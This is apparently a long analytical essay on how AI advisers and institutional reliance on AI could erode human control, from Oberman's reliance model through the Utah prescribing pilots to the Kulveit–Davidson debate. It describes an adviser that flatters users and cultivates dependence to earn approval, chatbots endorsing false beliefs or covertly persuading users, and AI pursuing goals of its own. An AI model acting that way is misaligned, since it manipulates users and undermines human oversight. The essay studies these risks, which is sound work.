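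Each round, the adviser chooses between two kinds of message and earns approval. A plain answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A cultivating message flatters the person or encourages dependence, and is slightly less useful, so it earns less approval in that round. But Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser rate the same answer more highly, so extra reliance brings more approval in later rounds. The adviser therefore benefits from cultivation only if it gives enough weight to the future and the relationship lasts long enough.

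In his numerical example, a cultivating message lowers approval by 0.1 units and raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 units in each later round. The adviser's objective, which values each round at 95% of the one before, stays the same as the length of the relationship varies. If a reset wipes out the reliance after 15 rounds, cultivating in the first round gains back about 0.097 units, so the best policy is never to cultivate. If the reset comes after 16 rounds, it gains back about 0.102 units and is worth doing. With no resets or fading, the formulas imply that the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds and stop once the person followed it about 47% of the time.

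Testing an AI system only once, before release, could miss this. A developer might confirm that users mostly ignore the system and that no single message could change their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. But the conversation itself increases reliance, so every later message would pass the same test while the limit rose. A cap on reliance that the conversation couldn't change would work better, and short sessions would remove the system's incentive to build reliance. Both measures would lose some good advice, and neither would undo what users had already been persuaded to do, such as the grower felling her apricot trees.

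Oberman measures a person's power by what she could secure no matter what her adviser said, and presents this as a quantitative version of Pettit's freedom from domination. If the adviser can recommend anything she might have done anyway, relying on it more never increases this power. By this measure, she can lose power even by relying on an adviser that only ever recommends what she would have chosen herself.

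The model leaves out much of what makes trust reasonable. A person in the model follows good and bad messages at the same rate, and nothing the adviser says can make her reliance fall faster than it would from disuse. The grower might start checking again after two ruined nights, but the model doesn't allow this. She also can't use advice to form her own plan, as a driver does when he infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The model treats reliance as a single number, although people may trust an adviser on frost and not on money.

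Oberman also holds the person's goals fixed and leaves changes in them to future work, so the model doesn't cover an adviser that supplies her goals. It also omits the skills people lose when they stop using them, which would make things worse and which no reset would repair. The numbers are illustrative, so they aren't evidence that real chatbots become dangerous at the sixteenth message.

### What people hand over in real conversations

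Some evidence supports the assumption that dependence leads to approval. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might press her into ranking economic needs above the forest, though she doesn't really value them more. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

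Under this definition, neither deference nor losing a skill is disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as a loss if someone forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation. The grower's adviser would even count as empowering, since it makes her beliefs about frost more accurate.

Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured potential, meaning the risk of a conversation disempowering someone. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their own health. The doctor disempowers patients only by acting against what the patients consider their interests. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

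Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, usually because the AI had endorsed what the user already believed. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in below 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message the AI had written. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken distorted actions in 0.018%, but found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements.

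In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This roughly matches Oberman's assumption, although nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Ratings fell below average when users had followed advice that went against their own values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs.

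A single conversation can't show whether the user ignored the advice, showed it to a friend, or followed it and regretted it a year later. It also can't show whether the user came to rely on the AI more over months, which matters most in the advice-channel model. Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the AI changed, the users changed, or different kinds of people left ratings.

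The study also doesn't measure displacement. Someone who let an excellent adviser make every decision in her life would count as having high potential for disempowerment, but not as disempowered if her beliefs were true and the decisions fitted her values.

### How far AI can move opinions

An adviser could also affect what people want by arguing with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved it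 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap, and limiting the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths closed it. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the quantity of its claims, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. People's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false, which suggests that listening carefully is not enough to catch a dishonest adviser.

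In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7. After about four and a half months, no effect on donations was detectable. The effects on opinion also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

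These participants had agreed to a long conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a custom-built assistant and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, they secretly instructed some of the assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other voters used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

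The secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot for a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had a conversation where the topic could come up within a day of the final survey, the secret campaign's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though the researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect.

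The campaign mostly failed because the assistant had few opportunities to persuade people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people in the secret group never encountered the subject. Those whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments but were no more persuaded, perhaps because passing remarks are much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

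A determined company might do better by training a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily. Their result is reassuring about covert persuasion through today's chatbots, because people seldom ask them about politics. They cite Anthropic's figure that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 asked for a voting recommendation. The result is much less reassuring about a society in which people ask an adviser what to do about everything, because their questions would give the adviser chances to persuade them. In both experiments, though, humans chose what the AI argued for, so the influence was largely human.

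### The case for deferring and the case against

If the grower overrules her adviser to stay in practice, she loses fruit. If a hospital or a city council does the same, other people suffer the consequences. In the toy example, following the adviser cuts errors from 30% to 10%, and overriding it without special knowledge brings some of those errors back. People already trust pharmacists and bridge engineers whose work they couldn't check. Someone who defers about means may also get more of what she wants, and she can use the evenings she once spent checking temperatures to decide what that is. On this view, people influence the future mainly through their aims, and they lose nothing important when something else makes the forecasts. Much of the dispute over handing decisions to aligned AI is about whether that would still be true of governments.

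The argument is convincing as long as the adviser stays accurate and loyal, but people who defer to it may become less able to tell if it stops being so. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to a decline in the mathematics that students retain, and reports that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not caused such a decline. It suggests that those tools took over narrow tasks and left the reasoning to the student. If the grower's skill decays until she is right only half the time, she will disagree with her adviser on half of all nights, whether it is excellent or useless, so her disagreement will no longer help her detect a bad adviser.

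Deference can also make a group worse off while making each member better off. Suppose 25 growers in the valley each predict frost correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote among them would be right about 98% of the time. If they all first adopt the forecast of an adviser that is right 90% of the time, each grower's forecast improves, but the vote's accuracy falls to 90% because it now reflects one opinion instead of 25. Real neighbours share many of their mistakes, so the loss would usually be smaller, and the growers could avoid it by voting before they consult the adviser. But they would have to keep making their own forecasts, even though each is less accurate than the adviser's.

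Meeting these objections doesn't require everyone to check everything, because a few growers who still walk the rows could warn the rest. The case for deference is strong when answers can be tested and someone independent keeps testing them, as with frost. It is weak for questions about what to value, and for decisions whose results appear only after the people who could have judged them are gone.

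### Informed trust and manipulation

A grower who trusts her AI adviser for good reasons ordinarily acts the same way as one whom it has manipulated, but they differ in what would make them stop following its advice. Informed trust rests on evidence that the adviser is reliable and acts in the grower's interest, so it weakens when the evidence does. If the adviser won her over by flattery or by hiding its goals, she would keep relying on it even if its advice got worse.

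Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does little to separate the two. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which such labels made policy messages no less persuasive to more than 1,500 Americans, although most of them believed the labels. That needn't mean anyone was fooled, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. It would be more useful to know whose aims the adviser serves and what instructions it has, but users can't easily discover this from their own conversations. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could, by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and watching for a political shift in its answers. The grower could then trust her adviser for much the same reason she trusts a pharmacist, which is that other people inspect their work.

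Cases are harder to judge when an adviser changes what somebody wants. Suppose it persuades the grower to switch from apricots to apples, and she is delighted. One standard is reflective endorsement, meaning approval that would survive full information and careful thought. She might still approve after learning that the adviser had left out the arguments against apples because they were weak, but probably not if it had left them out because a nursery was paying its maker. She would be equally delighted in both cases, so her delight can't show whether the change meets the standard. Sharma and colleagues found users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

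## When institutions keep human office-holders but run on AI

The fruit grower owns her orchard, so she can dismiss her AI adviser, and its mistakes mostly cost her own money. A minister or hospital director decides for other people, has more decisions to make than she can study, and may have rivals who decide faster. She may therefore follow AI even when she would rather think for herself. If most office-holders did this, AI could determine most of what institutions did even though humans still held every office.

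### How the better-informed party comes to decide

People in charge were losing control to better-informed subordinates long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the example of shareholders with little control over a company's board. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose. The shareholders have formal authority, but the executives and divisions hold much of the real authority.

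Their model has a principal, such as a minister, and an agent, such as a civil servant, who can carry out one of several projects or none. At first all the projects look alike to both of them, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose at random. Each then tries to find out what the projects are worth. If the minister succeeds, she picks her favourite, whatever the civil servant proposes. If only he succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because it is worth something to her and any other choice would be a guess. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

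E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here E is the minister's chance of finding out, and e is the civil servant's. B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from his favourite. The second half of the formula covers the cases where he has real authority. She could still overrule him in those cases, but she would expect to be worse off.

The minister may gain from knowing less. A civil servant who expects her to overrule him has less reason to study the projects, so e falls as E rises. As a toy example, suppose α is 0.8 and e equals 1 − E. She then gets 70% of the largest possible gain if she finds out half the time, but about 75%, with much less work, if she finds out only a tenth of the time. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisations keep their managers somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when they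 know nobody has time to interfere.

This reason for leaving subordinates alone is weaker for AI, because a system can analyse the projects just as thoroughly however often the minister overrules it. But her human staff may put in less effort if she delegates to the AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research in which an employer may resist delegating to a more accurate AI because employees would then have less incentive to develop their own judgement.

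The model also shows why approval is weak evidence that an adviser serves its principal well. The minister approves the proposal whenever α is above zero, since even a tenth of the value is better than nothing. If AI knew more than ministers about nearly everything, they would approve nearly everything it proposed, whether the proposals served them very well or were only slightly better than doing nothing.

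Real authority depends on more than who knows the most. The grower's adviser could gain it by drawing up her options, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the same point about managers who keep the final sign-off. Office rules also affect who has authority. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts a workplace where a manager decides whether to adopt an AI's recommendations with one where they become default assignments, which employees must justify overriding but can follow without explanation.

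The real authority that office-holders lose may also go to other people. According to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), the actual control that people with formal authority lack shifts to whoever designs and configures the AI agents. If a software company decides how heavily a hospital's AI weighs cost against waiting times, the company may have more real authority over the hospital than its director.

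### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing how far doctors can withdraw from decisions that AI makes. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its app to issue first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts a year and covers only creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients with severe acne have to see a doctor.

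ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

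The second stage resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal checks afterwards and overrules the agent only when a mistake is serious enough to justify the cost of reversing the decision. This would work very badly for surgery, but it suits acne creams because a doctor who finds a mistake after a week can usually stop the treatment before it does much harm.

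The last stage gives individual patients less protection. Suppose the app prescribes an unsuitable cream and nobody reports a problem. If the sample is random, a physician has a 10% chance of seeing the case. If the app makes the same mistake with 20 patients, the chance that a physician sees at least one of the cases is about 88%. Physicians would probably discover a recurring fault, but they would never contact most of the patients it affected.

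To move to the next stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. Agreement is a useful test only if the physicians form their own opinions. In the first stage they review prescriptions that the app has already written, and a physician showing cognitive surrender would agree with all of them. The app could then gain more independence because nobody had properly checked its work. Having two physicians review each case reduces this risk, and having them write their own prescriptions before seeing the app's would reduce it too.

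Utah's earlier pilot has been more controversial. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has been able to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it kept to a contract on safety and privacy. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

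In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's Matt Pavelle says that doctors are still in the loop but that "the AI is still doing all the work". Results from the first five months suggest that the system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the company's own physicians supplied the data. Utah has begun an independent review.

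Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about this pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen objected to the staged design, warning in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

That is a fair description, but continuous review by tired doctors isn't obviously safer than careful review of a sample. The physicians in Utah are giving up real authority over individual prescriptions, but people still chose the illness, the drugs and the safety targets. The state can also end either pilot while it still has plenty of doctors to take the work back.

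### Targets in Iran

Military officers may have much less time to check an AI's work. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, excessive reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored.

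Palantir denies there is evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

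Amodei's remark about the final decision concerns formal authority, but who had real authority depends on what the human could find out before deciding. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) counts human approval as substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that reviewers need competence and time.

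The pace of the strikes suggests that time was short, but doesn't prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so a single officer reviewing them all could have done little more than approve each one. Fifty officers working 12 hours each would have had 36 minutes per target, and they could have examined some targets days before the war. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal investigates less and approves more readily as a decision becomes more urgent, so rubber-stamping was a real danger.

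More time alone might not have helped. If the file on the school was out of date, an officer could have read every page and still approved the strike. She would have needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph or a colleague's warning, and someone willing to wait while she checked it. The report of ignored warnings is therefore at least as important as how many seconds she had.

If an AI selected the school and an officer approved the target without reviewing it, AI would have had real authority over that strike, but humans would still have made the decision to go to war. AI could effectively make thousands of such decisions without being the main force shaping the world, as long as people settle the larger questions themselves.

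### Why losing real authority might spread

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control over the larger questions too. People would replace one another with AI, one role at a time, because it did the work better or more cheaply. The argument does not assume that AI systems plot together or seize power, and the process could continue even while each system followed its instructions.

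Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more: these systems have always needed people to work, think and fight for them. A ruler who starves the population soon has no taxpayers or soldiers. If AI could do what the population does, this protection would disappear, and deliberate steering would also become harder.

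Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most people can buy what they want because someone pays them to work. Companies that replace workers with AI and stop supervising it closely would outcompete those that don't, and wages would eventually disappear. The change could begin before AI can do the work, since few people will spend ten years training for a job they expect a machine to take.

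Sharma and colleagues expect an intermediate step in which people compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams won because they were more efficient, but their work reflected human values less well, values could start to drift while humans still had the jobs.

The argument about culture is that ideas have needed to leave people at least able to survive, because an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with their communities. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on would not have this constraint. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because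 AI systems could reproduce it easily.

States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI income to a rentier state, which gets much of its money from a source such as oil and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Replacing human police and soldiers with AI would also remove an old safeguard, because humans can refuse to fire on a crowd. Politicians might "ostensibly make the decisions" while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. They would then resemble Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who has the formal right to decide but relies on a better-informed agent.

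The paper distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, humans lose their share of influence but may live very well. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People have money, but AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and materials, and necessities become unaffordable |
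| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little effect on where culture goes | People can't follow the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes hardly matter | The state pursues its own survival under laws nobody can understand |

Relative disempowerment is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment is closer to what he calls incapacitation. For culture, the paper compares relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who are marginal in the states where they live.

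Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy state to rescue people from an unhealthy economy would move the burden onto the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. The companies would also have money to spend on influencing government policy.

How likely all this is depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar accounts for assuming that progress will continue without interruption. The objection matters because the argument depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly every role. If even a few essential jobs still required humans, the people doing them would keep some of their bargaining power.

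### Davidson's reply

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that humanity will therefore lose economic power, because people will still own the companies and the computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because it is easy to add more AI workers. If some AI systems still earned much more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50%.

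Davidson thinks that if people keep the money, they will probably keep their influence over culture. AI may make most of the films, but humans will decide which to watch. People who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

He agrees that most people could lose their influence over the state once it no longer needs their work. But he expects power to pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners, and can't see how they would lose it in turn. He thinks a few dozen people, each with a truthful and extremely capable AI adviser, should be able to see disaster coming and agree to avoid it. He guesses that if people solved AI alignment, universal disempowerment would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

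Davidson also asks what would be wrong with handing decisions to aligned AI. He says humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. He thinks refusing to hand over control to a better decision-maker "could be a grave mistake". He expects humans to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and is content with this if the decisions are good for people.

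Davidson therefore agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about much of what would happen in the offices, but disagrees about whether human aims would still determine the results. If Davidson is right about the small group of owners and officials, humans will remain the main force shaping the future, though most people will have no more say than the tenants in the mayor's city.

Davidson tried to build a stronger version of the argument. In his story, about 20 leading AI companies sell systems that spend most of their effort on worthless goals of their own, without trying to seize power. People who use these systems anyway get ahead of their neighbours, and adopt beliefs that make using them seem acceptable. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes this large were unlikely. He also thought people could wait and respond to gradual problems as they appeared,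 with AI's help. Such problems are harder to respond to if their early stages look like prosperity.

### What ownership depends on

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments. He thought he and Davidson disagreed partly over what "aligned" means. If it meant AI that carries out humanity's considered wishes, he would accept Davidson's conclusion. But he had in mind AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Such an AI could faithfully serve a company or ministry that had stopped serving people.

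Kulveit also argued that ownership and tax are less secure than they look, because both work only if the state enforces them. Davidson replied that property already rests entirely on the state, so he couldn't see what would change. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf answered that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but in a world without wages everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension.

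This seems like a good answer for people who live on government payments. Davidson's notes suggest a partial remedy, in which the state gives everyone a sum to invest and lets them spend only the returns. A later government could still confiscate the investments, but it would have to take them from every voter at once. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI and argues that governments should pass such laws before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing matters because people can bargain more easily while their work is still worth something.

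On culture, Kulveit objected that Davidson treated people's wants as fixed. Culture largely creates those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what people spend their money on. His example was anonymous social media posters who earn very little yet influence some of the richest people in the world. Davidson pointed out that humans would own the AI producing the culture. But owners don't necessarily control its effects, since a company that sells attention will tend to publish whatever attracts the most of it.

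A third dispute was about how much control leaders have. Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people control large states and companies, since the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves her. If a government's AI were aligned with the state as a whole, he expected humans to end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it were aligned with the president, he expected the country to become a personal dictatorship, and citizens and officials to resist. Davidson asked why leaders in the first case wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect the people the state exists to serve.

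Another co-author of the paper suggested that leaders might notice and go along with it. An ambitious owner could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over her domain afterwards. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. This requires leaders to care much more about beating each other than about what happens later, but it doesn't require anyone to be deceived. Davidson's few dozen people might manage to agree on limits, though agreement gets harder as the group grows.

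### Kings who kept their crowns

Kulveit's best-known example of formal power without real power is the British monarchy. The British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The present king has practically no say over them, although the collectors still work in his name. But he is rich and safe, so the monarchy's loss of power was relative rather than absolute.

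One commenter objected that kings knew they were losing this power and often lost it by force. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and lost his throne, the American colonies left by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, but they had seen what happened to kings who refused. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to the usual idea of an AI takeover than to a gradual, unnoticed shift of power.

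The same commenter thought that persuasion had played a smaller part. Aristocrats read Voltaire, and some came to believe that they should have less power. They put up with his opinions because nobody on their own side was as witty. AI could make such persuasion less likely, since even a poorly funded group could produce plenty of entertaining arguments for keeping humans in charge, and people who preferred those arguments could read them instead.

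The history counts against using kings as evidence that rulers lose power without noticing. But noticing may not help, since Charles I understood the threat and still lost his throne. The comparison also has a limit that favours Kulveit's argument. A king's rivals had to take his power from him, but a minister can stop deciding without having any rival, by approving drafts she no longer has time to understand.

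Aghion and Tirole's shareholders may be a closer parallel. They have limited control over large companies because managers know more than they do, and this came about without violence. They can still recover control through a takeover or a vote to replace the board, though this is expensive. A parliament that relied on AI could recover control only if it still had people able to run the country without that system, or a replacement it had good reason to trust.

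## When people gradually merge with machines

A minister who approves everything her AI proposes is still separate from it, and her successor could replace the AI. If she merged with it, so that part of her own reasoning ran on hardware, nobody could compare her judgement with the machine's, and there might be no fact about which of them had made a decision.

### Four routes

Only some of the technologies that could alter people's minds involve machines. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, list biological enhancements such as genetic changes that make children cleverer or treatments that keep the brain alive for longer. People altered in this way might differ greatly from people today but would have no artificial parts, so if they ran the world, it would be hard to argue that AI had displaced humans.

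Brain–computer interfaces carry signals between a brain and a computer. The US National Institutes of Health's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes one used by Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that weakened his muscles until he could hardly speak. Electrodes pick up his brain's signals when he tries to talk. Software turns them into words from a vocabulary of 125,000 and speaks them in a copy of his old voice. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost 23 months. He rated 79% of over 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct, and could correct another 13%.

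Neuralink had 21 people in its trials by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Its implant lets paralysed people control computers, phones and robotic limbs. Seven people have joined its British trial, according to *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* by UCLH, the London hospital trust running it. These devices restore lost abilities but don't make anyone cleverer. Harrell can tell when his device is wrong because he knows what he meant to say. He would lose that check if an implant suggested what to say.

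Step-by-step replacement goes further, because a device takes over work that brain tissue used to do. Turner and Schneider mention a laboratory at the University of Southern California that is developing an artificial hippocampus for people with severe memory impairment. The hippocampus is the part of the brain that forms new memories.

The last route is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running the mind on a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, but an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write just as she did. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, whereas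 an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. If people believed they were uploading themselves but had only made good simulations, AI that imitated them would have displaced them.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Mapping a young zebrafish's brain costs roughly $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

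Research on fruit flies is further along. After researchers released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly. The virtual fly playing Beat Saber, a music game, had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw. The map shows how many connections link each pair of neurons, but not how strong or fast those connections are.

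### A century of small changes

As a toy example, suppose everyone starts with an entirely biological mind, and the artificial share of human thinking then rises by one percentage point a year for a century. No separate AI ever holds power, and people go on having children and running their own affairs.

A biologist who defines humans as beings with human brains would date displacement to about year 50, after which most thinking runs on hardware. A genealogist who can trace everyone alive in year 100 back to people alive at the start would say that displacement never happened. A third observer, who wants to know whether people in year 100 still care about what humans used to care about, can't name a year until somebody has measured those people's values.

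Nothing special happens in year 50, the biologist's date. People in year 49 and year 51 think in nearly the same way. Philosophers call this a sorites problem, after the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. Similarly, replacing one percent of the mind never seems to turn a human into an AI, but a hundred such steps replace the whole mind. The word "human" has clear cases at both ends of the century but no sharp boundary between them.

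Forecasters could solve this by stipulating a boundary. Many laws make people adults at 18, although people mature gradually, and this works well enough because courts and shops need some answer. Forecasters could similarly agree that displacement happens when the artificial share passes 50%, and then check who was right. The date would depend heavily on the cut-off, since 30% would give year 30 and 90% would give year 90, but everyone would at least know what it meant.

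They would also have to agree on how to measure the artificial share. Suppose the brain does 100 units of work, and devices add to that work without replacing any of it. The artificial share reaches 50% when the devices also do 100 units, and 90% when they do 900. By year 90 the biologist would say that AI had displaced humans decades ago, even though people's brains still did all their original work. If they counted only the work that devices had taken over from the brain, the share would stay at zero throughout.

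A cut-off can't settle the dispute between the biologist and the genealogist either. They could agree on the artificial share in every year and still disagree, because the biologist classifies people by what they are made of and the genealogist by their ancestry. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of a human mostly matches the genealogist's, so it would probably count a woman born in year 90 as human however much of her mind was artificial, as long as she was still a biological creature.

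The observer who cares about values would have trouble finding something to compare them with. Values changed a great deal between 1826 and 1926 without any implants, so a change over the toy century wouldn't show that the devices caused it. Researchers could compare people who had devices with people who didn't, but only while there were still enough people without them. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* mentions that emulated people could possibly provide a "ground-truth" for human values, but doesn't examine the idea. Someone could emulate a few thousand people in year 0, pause them, and ask them in year 100 what they thought of their descendants. They might be appalled, but that wouldn't show that the devices were to blame, since a visitor from 1826 might also be appalled by the present.

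### Whether Dave survives

The philosopher David Chalmers worked through almost the same example for one person in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did, until none of the original tissue is left after 100 months. Chalmers asks whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be Dave.

Chalmers thinks Dave's consciousness would either vanish suddenly, fade away or last throughout. If it vanished when surgeons replaced one part, they could replace that part in smaller pieces, and eventually replacing a single neuron or less would have to end his consciousness, which Chalmers thinks extremely unlikely. If it faded, Dave might at some point see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone who was still conscious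 could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that Dave would most likely stay conscious, provided that circuits can copy everything relevant that neurons do.

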